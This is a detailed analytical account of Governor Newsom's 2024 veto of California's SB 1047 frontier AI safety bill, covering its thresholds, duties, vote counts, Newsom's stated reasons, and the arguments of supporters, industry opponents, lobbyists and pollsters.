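# The New York Times account of Newsom's SB 1047 veto, September 2024

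## The Times report and the bill that Newsom vetoed

On 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, better known as Senate Bill (SB) 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to take precautions against catastrophes such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on the power grid. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, and both houses of the legislature had passed it a month earlier.

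The New York Times reported the veto the same day in an article by Cecilia Kang. The article covered Newsom's reasons, Wiener's reaction and the reactions of technology companies and AI safety advocates. This account is based on the underlying documents and other coverage, not on the article's text.

Readers need to know something about the bill to judge the explanations given that day. The final version was about 25 pages long, and the bill had changed a good deal over the summer.

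### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 was aimed at "covered models", its term for the most expensive frontier models (the largest and most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 calculations and that computing cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing.

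The bill defines a "computing cluster" as a group of linked machines that can in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the compute threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum and would take longer.

The bill would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model (trained it on additional data) if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Some summaries of the bill include only the dollar figure.

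California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations updating the operation counts by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, so that the law would keep covering the models that posed a significant risk. The agency could not have changed the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation. A model that cost $80 million to train would therefore have stayed outside the definition however dangerous it turned out to be. This limit is relevant to Newsom's objection that smaller models could be just as dangerous as large ones.

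### What developers would have had to do

The bill set a high bar for the "critical harms" it dealt with. One was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that caused mass casualties. Another was a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. A third was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if its actions would be a serious enough crime when done by a person. The bill also covered other harms of comparable severity.

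The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, even if a model had supplied it. It excluded harm from a model working together with other software, unless the model had materially contributed to the software's ability to do the damage. The bill was not aimed at deepfakes, biased hiring tools or privacy violations.

The bill would have required a developer to protect a covered model against theft and misuse, and to write a "safety and security protocol", before starting to train it. The protocol had to describe how the company would test for critical harms, what safeguards it would use and under what conditions it would shut the model down. It had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions to protect public safety, trade secrets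 and other confidential information, and the state attorney general could have asked to see the full version.

Before releasing a model, the developer also had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

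The bill held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explained it in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. The idea is familiar in American injury law, and the Senate Judiciary Committee noted in its analysis of the bill that Californians are already responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. A catastrophe would not by itself have proved a violation, because one could happen even if the developer had been careful. Courts would have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the company had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its protocol compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. None of these factors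 was conclusive. Because of the comparison with competitors, industry practice would have helped to set the standard, and a company noticeably sloppier than its peers would have been at the greatest legal risk.

The bill's shutdown provision required a developer to be able to halt the training of a covered model and the operation of every copy and derivative under its own control. If a company had published a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it behaves), it had no duty to shut down copies that other people were running on their own machines. When carrying out a shutdown, the developer also had to consider whether the shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, since hospitals or utilities might by then depend on the model.

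From 1 January 2026, the bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance, and to publish the auditor's report with the same kinds of redaction. An executive ranked at least as high as the chief technology officer would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm.

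The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. It barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who went to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner, if the employees had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the law or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This part was broader than the rest of the bill because the model did not have to be a covered one. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection.

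The attorney general would have been the bill's main enforcer and could have sued for penalties, damages and court orders. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million floor, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

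The bill would also have created two public bodies. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the Government Operations Agency's regulations and guidance before they took effect. The governor would have appointed five of the members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. No member could have had a financial interest in a company the board regulated. A consortium would have planned CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster, preferably within the University of California. It would have produced only a framework for the cluster, and only if a later budget paid for the work, although Wiener's office, in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, presented CalCompute as something the bill would establish.

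### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and three Senate committees approved it with no votes against. The full Senate passed it 32–1 on 21 May, according to the bill history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) gives the same count. Opposition grew slightly in the Assembly, where committees approved the bill 8–0 in June, 9–1 in early July and 11–3 on 15 August.

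The last of those votes came with a large set of amendments, which entered the bill's text on 19 August. Bustamante (2024), in *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, attributed them to industry advice. Calvin gives the fullest list. As a lawyer for one of the bill's sponsors, Calvin had reason to make the changes sound reassuring, but the final text confirms the main ones.

Wiener's biggest cut was the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would have overseen the law. Its most important jobs went to the existing Government Operations Agency, while the Board of Frontier Models stayed and grew from five members to nine. Wiener also dropped the penalty of perjury for false statements about compliance, and a rule that would have made developers and cloud providers charge uniform prices. Developers no longer faced civil penalties for violations that had caused neither harm nor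 an imminent threat. The attorney general could still seek a court order in such cases, though Calvin said the bar for getting one was high.

The amendments also changed the main duty, replacing "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe with reasonable care throughout the bill. Calvin said this was because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. For people who build on other companies' models, the amendments added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning. They also made some requirements stricter. Developers now had to publish their protocols and audit reports, rather than only send them to the Frontier Model Division.

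A critic who objected to perjury charges or the Frontier Model Division in late September, when Newsom vetoed the bill, was objecting to provisions that were no longer in it.

The Assembly amended SB 1047 again on 22 August and passed it on 28 August. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) lists by name the 48 members who voted for it and the 16 who voted against. The changes meant the Senate had to vote again, and on 29 August it approved the softened bill by 30 to 9, with eight more votes against than the stricter version had drawn there in May.

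The official counts are 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the final Senate vote, but other figures are in circulation. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) gave the Assembly vote as 41–9, and Wiener's office announced it as 49–15. The office's release *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gave the final Senate vote as 29–9. The newspaper's figure is probably an early count, since 41 votes is the bare majority that a bill needs in the Assembly. State law, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Government Code section 9925*, lets members add or change votes after the announcement if four fifths of the house consent. Late additions may account for some of the differences, but the journal records no vote change on SB 1047, and the 49–15 figure remains unexplained.

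The bill reached Newsom on 9 September. Twenty days later he returned it to the Senate unsigned, with a letter of explanation.

### Could the legislature have overridden the veto?

Under Article IV of the California constitution, which Justia's *California Constitution* reproduces, a vetoed bill still becomes law if two thirds of the members of each house vote for it again. The California Budget & Policy Center puts that at 54 votes in the 80-member Assembly and 27 in the 40-member Senate. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) prints the same Senate figure, "Vote required: 27", above Newsom's letter.

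In August, 30 senators voted for SB 1047, three more than an override needed, but only 48 Assembly members did, six too few. Those 48 were three quarters of the members who voted that day, but the constitution bases the threshold on the whole membership, so an absence or an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. FastDemocracy lists 15 members as not voting. If six of them had voted for the bill, it would have had enough support in both houses to override a veto, at least on paper.

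Voting for a bill is a much smaller step than voting to overrule a governor. OneVoter's *blakeslee attempts veto override* (2012) counted only six overrides in the preceding 72 years, the latest in 1979, and attributed their rarity to legislators' view that an override is a serious insult to the governor. Lawmakers had until 30 November 2024 to act on SB 1047. The bill history shows no override vote in either house, and its last entry, dated the day of the veto, lists the Senate's consideration of the veto as pending.

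## The reasons Newsom gave

In his short veto letter, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for SB 1047 but objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate.

### The argument of the veto message

Newsom described the main question as whether to regulate AI models by the cost and computing power of their training or by their "actual risks". Cost and computing power are easy to measure but only indirectly indicate what a model can do. Newsom warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so. This could happen through distillation, for example, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a large one. The AI researcher Ashwinee Panda called the warning prescient because of distillation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a point-by-point critique of Newsom's letter, quoted Panda's comment.

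Newsom also thought that a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He didn't explain this further in the letter, but he was presumably worried that people would think the problem was solved and stop pressing for rules on everything else.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it put strict requirements on "even the most basic functions" whenever a large system performed them. The journalists Ben Fritz and Preetika Rana, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, gave the examples of smaller models that sometimes make important decisions involving electrical grids or medical records, and bigger ones that may only answer customer service questions.

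Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. The letter does not define the phrase, but it seems to mean a study of what models can do, how fast they are improving and where that is likely to lead. Newsom added that any rules would have to keep pace with the technology.

Despite these criticisms, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors", and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did nothing. He thus rejected two common arguments against the bill: that there was no real problem and that states should leave the matter to Washington. In September 2026 he asked state agencies for recommendations on some of the vetoed measures, including a "kill switch", as Kuang (2026) reported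 in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.

### Two invented cases

Two imaginary models help test the argument. One is a very large general-purpose model, above both SB 1047 thresholds, which its developer uses only to summarise documents. The other is a small biology model that costs a few thousand dollars to train and can help design a more contagious virus.

Newsom was right to the extent that SB 1047 would have covered the document summariser. The developer would have had to write a safety protocol, test the model and hire an auditor, even if the model only ever shortened reports.

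However, it is misleading to describe the bill as regulating basic functions, because these duties fell on the company that trained the model. A law firm that used the model to summarise contracts would have had no duties under the bill. Mowshowitz made a similar point, writing that the bill did not restrict functions and was concerned only with whether a model was safe to release. But he went too far in adding that a developer was "in the clear" after release, since the audits, annual compliance statements and incident reports would have continued.

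Newsom's letter contains two tests, which can lead to different conclusions about whether his own approach would have covered the summariser. If what matters is where and how people use the system, the summariser passes easily, unless the documents are something like medical records. If what matters is "actual risks", the result depends on what else the model can do. Mowshowitz argued that people can quickly put a sufficiently general model to almost any use, and that a developer who publishes the weights has no control over which. A model that can summarise a virology paper may also be able to explain it to someone planning an attack, so its harmless use as a summariser is weak evidence that the risk is low.

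The biology model supports Newsom's argument much better. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) reports that training RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took four weeks on eight graphics processors and at most 3.7×10^20 operations, and cost about $10,000. That is roughly 270,000 times less computing than SB 1047's threshold, and a ten-thousandth of its $100 million cost floor. RoseTTAFold is a popular research tool and may not be dangerous, but a dangerous model of the same size would have been far outside the bill. Even the whistleblower rules, which extended to smaller models, applied only at companies that also developed a covered model.

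Newsom's "actual risks" test would catch the biology model if someone examined it, but the test based on use might miss it. A researcher running the model on a laptop is not obviously working in a high-risk environment, and the model is not making critical decisions about anyone. It is unclear whether data on viruses would count as sensitive.

A lower threshold for biological models could have closed the gap. President Biden's executive order on AI had already set a separate reporting threshold for them of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of SB 1047's but still about 270 times what RoseTTAFold needed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) leaves open whether such thresholds make sense. Specialised biological tools generally need about 100 times less computing power than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Newsom was right that computing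 power is a poor measure of risk here, but a law that covered these tools would have reached many small developers.

### Too few models and too many uses

Senator Scott Wiener thought the criticisms contradicted each other. In a release from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarized them as a claim that the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far".

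That is consistent, because if size is a bad guide to danger, a rule based on size will restrict some harmless things and miss some dangerous ones. The two invented cases are an example of each mistake. Similarly, a law requiring muzzles for all dogs over 40 kilograms would restrain many placid Great Danes and leave vicious terriers unmuzzled.

It is less clear why missing the small models was a reason to veto the bill. A law that covers only some dangerous models is usually better than no law, and the legislature can extend it later. Michael Cohen, another commenter quoted by Mowshowitz, pointed out that Newsom could have started with rules for the biggest models and broadened them afterwards. Mowshowitz called the idea that the bill was too narrow "Obvious Nonsense" and did not believe that a lower threshold would have made Newsom any more likely to sign.

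The letter's only answer to this objection is the "false sense of security", which would make a partial law worse than none. Newsom offered no evidence for it. It also would have been easier to sign the bill and warn the public about its limits. Governors can attach a message to a bill they sign, and Newsom did so the same day with another AI bill, SB 896.

The bill's exemption for small models also had a purpose. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, described it as a stand-in for exempting small companies. The journalist Kelsey Piper likewise saw good reasons to treat the most expensive models differently, such as making it easier for startups to enter the market. Mowshowitz, who quotes both, expected rules based on use to hit small firms and universities hardest, because everyone who deployed an AI system would have to comply. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who had similar fears, cited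 the Newsom administration's own requirement that would-be state contractors document all their uses of generative AI.

The remaining complaint, that SB 1047 burdened harmless large models, is fair, but the burden would have fallen on companies spending over $100 million on a single model. CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* reported that no model had yet cost that much, although some experts expected one within a year. Nobody can tell that a large general-purpose model is harmless without testing it. SB 1047 used size to determine which developers had to test their models, and then used the remaining risk to determine whether they could release them. Newsom treated size and actual risk as alternatives, which overlooks this combination. A law without a size threshold would still need some way to decide who has to look for the risks.

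### Did the bill lack evidence?

Senator Scott Wiener said leading AI experts had helped write SB 1047, so any suggestion that it had no empirical basis was "patently absurd". His office also cited the support of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited AI researchers, and a survey in which 70 percent of AI researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. In KQED's *California Blinks*, Wiener said people were already trying to cause the harms the bill addressed, and the question was whether AI would make it easier for them.

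Expert opinion is only a partial answer to Newsom, because it is evidence that the risks deserve attention but not that 10^26 operations or $100 million was the right threshold. But Newsom also insisted that the state act before a catastrophe, so he could not consistently demand too much proof. Nobody can show in advance how often AI will cause a disaster that has never happened. The best available evidence would probably be tests of what models can do and reports of near misses, and SB 1047 would have required developers to produce both.

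Newsom cited the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was writing guidance on national security risks, as an example of evidence-based work. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill already required developers to consider the institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it.

The yearly updates to the operation counts also made the bill more adaptable than a reader of the letter might think. The fixed cost floor was a weakness, though, because $100 million buys a more powerful model as computing gets cheaper.

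### What Newsom had said earlier in September

On 17 September, twelve days before the veto, Newsom discussed the bill at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. His emphasis was quite different from that of the veto letter. Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that he feared the bill would discourage AI development and that signing the wrong bills over a few years could badly damage California's competitiveness. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," Newsom said.

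The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Newsom also talked about a "deep sense of responsibility" to deal with the more extreme dangers. He had just listened backstage to two leaders in the field argue over whether he should sign the bill. The newspaper's veto-day report, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, quotes an interview from the same month in which Newsom said the decision on a bill like this depends on "who the last person on the call was".

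Newsom had already given some of the letter's reasoning at Dreamforce. He said there that he was weighing "demonstrable" risks against hypothetical ones, and he called some of the other AI bills "more surgical", which fits his later complaint that SB 1047 burdened harmless uses. The letter gave much less space to competitiveness. In it, Newsom boasted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, but he did not predict that companies would leave or fall behind. He also did not mention open-source software, although CBS News reported that critics had argued the bill would discourage developers from sharing it.

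None of these reports of Newsom's September remarks mention the complaint about small models. Mowshowitz concluded that it was an excuse made up afterwards. That is possible, but a few quotations from a conference and an interview don't cover all of a governor's concerns, and Newsom may have come across the argument later in the month. Wiener's account is more damaging. The senator told KQED that the governor's office had not engaged with Wiener's office while the bill was going through the legislature. Newsom could have asked for a broader bill then if he had wanted one.

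### The announcements of 29 September

Newsom announced the veto as part of a larger package. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the Office of the Governor of California said that Newsom had signed 17 bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days. The release lists 18, but two, AB 1831 and SB 1381, have identical descriptions, so the office may have counted them as one.

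Most of the bills were about particular uses of AI, such as election deepfakes, sexual images, digital copies of performers and decisions by health insurers. SB 896, the closest in subject to SB 1047, told the state's Office of Emergency Services to study how generative AI could threaten critical infrastructure, including in ways that could cause mass casualties. The office was to study water systems in the coming year and communications after that. SB 896 did not require AI developers to do anything.

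AB 2013, one of the bills Newsom signed, does not fit his preference for regulating uses. It required developers to publish information about their training data before making a generative AI system available to Californians. Apart from a few exceptions, such as systems built for national defence, it applied whatever the system was for. Newsom evidently did not object to every rule aimed at the developers of AI models.

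Newsom also asked three experts to help design "workable guardrails": Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047, according to CBS News. Their effort became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Although the letter had warned about small models, the governor's office said the experts would concentrate on the capabilities and risks of frontier models, which SB 1047 had also singled out.

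## How Wiener, safety advocates and the industry explained the veto

Some supporters of SB 1047 said the technology industry had pressured Newsom into vetoing it. Opponents, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, said the bill would have done more harm than good.

### The case that industry pressure defeated the bill

In a statement from his office, Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said the large AI labs had made "admirable commitments" to monitor and reduce the risks of their models, but that nobody could enforce them and voluntary commitments "rarely work out well for the public". With Congress paralysed, he said, the companies faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

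Anthropic (2024), one of those companies and the maker of the Claude models, agreed with part of this. It told Newsom in August that some developers still had no safety protocol and that others were vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its protocol or its test results. Lawrence Lessig (2024), a law professor at Harvard, thought this explained the opposition. He argued in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill* that companies wanted to keep promising safety without any obligation to deliver it.

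Wiener also complained about timing, saying he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms earlier, "when there was time to make changes to the bill". In an interview with the legal affairs publication Lawfare, he said he had published an outline in September 2023 solely to collect comments from companies, investors, academics and activists. Newsom's office therefore had about a year to respond. When reporters asked Newsom about the bill in May 2024, according to KQED, he said only that lawmakers had to balance calls for regulation against overdoing it, which was too general to guide an amendment. The complaint is a fair criticism of how Newsom handled the bill, but it is weak evidence about his motives, since an office can neglect a bill for many reasons.

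Of the bill's three sponsors, only Economic Security California Action blamed the industry outright that day. Its director, Teri Olle, said the bill's failure showed "the enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry", which in her view wanted to keep its profits and hands-off regulation. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto "an unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety", because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth organisation, said young people should not have to inherit the damage AI causes, and promised to continue the campaign.

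Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* quotes the nonprofit Accountable Tech, which called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies". Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* argued that Newsom vetoed the bill because he had presidential ambitions and could not risk alienating rich donors and investors.

### The case against the bill

OpenAI objected mainly to regulation by a state rather than the federal government. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which federal agencies had the expertise to handle. It also argued that states competing for the few available specialists would spread them too thinly. The company was happy for states to deal with deepfakes and biased hiring.

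Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported. He was nearly right, because OpenAI raised no specific objection to the required tests or audits, though it disliked the enforcement role the bill gave to the attorney general and the Board of Frontier Models.

The argument for federal rather than state regulation depended on Congress acting. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, praised the veto in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI Bill* (2024) and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". KQED reported that the committee had recently advanced nine bills with uncertain prospects in the full House,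 and that no committee had approved anything on the scale of SB 1047. Anthropic agreed that national security was in theory a federal matter but doubted that Congress would act in time. Newsom also doubted this, so by his own account the objection cannot explain his veto.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, sent Wiener a much more detailed attack on 2 August. The firm warned that the bill would push developers out of California, deter investment and help China catch up (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It said large companies had "armies of lawyers" to handle the paperwork, while start-ups did not. It also argued that building bioweapons and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes, so the new duties would add little safety for their cost.

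The August amendments dealt with the firm's complaints about perjury, the Frontier Model Division and cheap fine-tuning. Another objection was wrong from the start. The firm counted three existing models above a threshold of 3×10^25 operations and expected the number to at least triple within a year, but that threshold applied to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. A model trained from scratch had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered. The firm also called the $100 million floor "largely meaningless" because many start-ups had raised more than that, but the floor applied to the computing cost of a single model, and a start-up's funding also has to pay for staff, data and its other models.

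The firm's complaint about audits was stronger, because the field had no standard measures of AI safety and it was unclear what an auditor would check. Anthropic had a similar worry that auditors under the amended bill would have to judge whether a company had taken reasonable care, and that audits could stray from the core safety questions if the state handled this badly.

Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener dismissed the threat of companies leaving California as a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to any business serving Californians, wherever it was based. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that a company could escape the bill by moving, because the bill did not require any link between a developer and California and courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. If the firm was right, adding a sentence that applied the bill's duties to companies doing business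 in California would have removed the incentive to leave. The firm would still have objected, because it also thought the bill placed an unconstitutional burden on interstate commerce.

On 6 September a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) wrote to Newsom, objecting that the bill was "demanding unrealistic guarantees" and created liability "regardless of culpability". Neither charge was accurate by then, because the bill required only reasonable care. The coalition had a stronger objection to the "know your customer" rules for cloud computing providers, which Anthropic also listed among the problems that the amendments had not fixed.

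The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, campaigned for a veto partly with an AI-generated song, according to Pluribus News' *Newsom vetoes major AI safety bill*. Pluribus News reported separately that the group also derided the bill as "based on science fiction fantasies". In a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), it and other groups made the more serious objection that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Of all the industry's objections, this one is closest to the reason Newsom gave.

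### Open-source release and liability

The most heated dispute was about open-source AI, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the bill would kill open-source AI. Meta had an interest in the outcome because it gave away the weights of its Llama models.

Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom later chose as an adviser, argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...* (2024) that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if its maker could shut it down. She argued that developers would also hold back if they were liable for misuse by others that they could not fully predict, and that universities would suffer most because their students and researchers depend on open models. Li also had a business interest in AI. Brice (2024), in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety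 bill*, noted that her start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million.

Eight House Democrats from California, including Lofgren, made similar arguments in a letter to Newsom on 15 August. Lessig replied to the representatives two weeks later and pointed out that the shutdown requirement covered only models "controlled by" their developer, so Li's fear about other people's copies does not apply to the bill Newsom vetoed.

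Lessig also compared the shutdown capability to a circuit breaker and said it would make open models more attractive, because companies building on them would face less risk of being sued. This doesn't fit well with his other point. A company's own copy of an open model would have been outside the developer's control, so the bill would not have given that company a circuit breaker.

Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call that a developer could do all the proper safety tests and still be liable if someone else modified the model and caused harm. Lessig denied that misuse alone would create liability. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that their models and derivatives did not pose "unreasonable risks" of critical harm, and he asked what other industry could release a product that posed such risks.

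Lessig was right about the standard, but an open release makes it harder to meet. A company cannot recall a model's weights once they are published or monitor how people use them, and others may be able to remove the safeguards with a little extra training. A careful developer would have had to consider this before release, and to keep the weights private if the remaining risk was unreasonable. The bill would have discouraged the open release of dangerous models, which was part of its purpose. It might also have discouraged the release of some safe ones, if a company's lawyers were cautious enough. Neither side had good evidence of how often that would happen.

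Wiener had tried to limit the bill's effect on open-source developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that he supported open models and cited the $10 million floor for fine-tuning as a response to the open-source community. The bill's safety-testing duties would not have applied to a university lab adapting a published model on a small budget. The bill could have hurt such a lab only indirectly, by leading Meta or another large company to stop publishing its best models.

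Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia — not big tech — to dominate", but the bill's main duties fell on big tech, which weakens her argument. In August, she had called the bill "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico reported that Wiener might one day run for Pelosi's seat against her daughter, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

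### A divided industry

Anthropic initially wrote in a letter that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" and proposed changes. After the August amendments adopted many of them, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. Amodei thought the rules were probably feasible for companies like Anthropic, but he remained concerned about the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that he considered open to abuse.

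ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* called Anthropic a proponent of the bill, but Brice wrote that the company had declined to explicitly support or oppose the final version. Brice's description is closer to the letter. After the veto, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the bill imperfect but "a promising first step".

Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok chatbot, supported the bill more directly. He said it was a "tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, since governments regulate other technologies that put the public at risk.

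On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill. They called its requirements "feasible and appropriate", according to Transformer. The signatories were self-selected and a small share of the companies' staff, so the letter cannot show what most AI workers thought. But they knew the work, and some were contradicting their own employers. Together with Anthropic's letter, theirs is good evidence that leading developers could have complied.

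Anthropic's Amodei wrote that the bill attracted so much opposition partly because its proponents "underrated" the need to avoid unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process". By this account, Wiener's early drafts turned people against the bill, and the later amendments did not win them back. This would help explain why critics were still attacking guarantees and criminal penalties after the bill had changed.

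### The evidence on lobbying

KQED reported that Newsom's office heard from industry insiders for and against the bill, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities. ABC News reported that many AI companies had spent the past year working with the California Chamber of Commerce to sway the governor and lawmakers against AI regulation. Among the bill's supporters, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about AI risks, paid for advertisements, and more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill.

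The companies' lobbying disclosures are the best official evidence. LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials this summer* (2024) reported that Google spent $10.7 million between July and September, more than any other employer of lobbyists in the state and about 41 times its average for the previous two quarters. Amazon spent more than $918,000, and Meta nearly $366,000.

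Google paid the California Taxpayers Association $2.75 million and the Computer and Communications Industry Association $7 million. Both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made technology platforms pay for news. These payments made up most of Google's total, so the total is not strong evidence of pressure over SB 1047. Roughly $1 million was left for everything else. Google's disclosure lists the governor's office, several state agencies and more than 30 bills without a breakdown, so it doesn't show how much the company spent opposing SB 1047.

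Wiener played down Google's role in the Capitol. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he told the reporters, adding that the company's campaign against SB 1047 was "much more online and on social media". Google gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, but the legislature had already passed the bill and none of the money went to Newsom.

Reports of personal contacts are more suggestive. Transformer wrote that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and confidant of Newsom. It also said that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor who was close to Newsom and Pelosi and had stakes in several AI companies, had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. If so, opponents had unusually good access to the governor. But Transformer did not report what either man said to Newsom or how Newsom responded.

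After the veto, the investor Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing "California Dynamism, economic growth, and freedom to compute".

Nothing in this reporting indicates that Newsom had intended to sign the bill and changed his mind, so it does not show that lobbying decided the matter. He may have agreed with the opponents, since he was already enthusiastic about AI. KQED noted that in 2024 he had signed an agreement with the chipmaker Nvidia and started a trial of AI for tax advice. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, suggested to KQED that officials who could not judge the bill's effects themselves may have heard many people in the industry call it dangerous and decided that a veto was safer. In that case lobbying would have mattered a good deal, even without any threat or favour.

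### What the polls asked

Supporters also said Newsom had gone against public opinion. Most polls found large majorities for the bill, but the results depended heavily on how pollsters described it.

| Who paid for or ran the poll | How the question described the proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation (late August 2024) | Companies must test advanced AI and are liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take "appropriate precautions" | About 70% of Californians in support |
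| Economic Security Project, whose California arm co-sponsored the bill (YouGov) | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophes such as biological weapons | 78% of US registered voters in support; 80% wanted Newsom to sign |
| Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill (David Binder Research) | Almost the same description as in the YouGov poll | 77% of Californians in support |
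| California Chamber of Commerce | A new state agency would decide how companies develop AI, and "small startup companies" could face fines of tens of millions of dollars | 28% in support, 46% opposed, 26% neutral |

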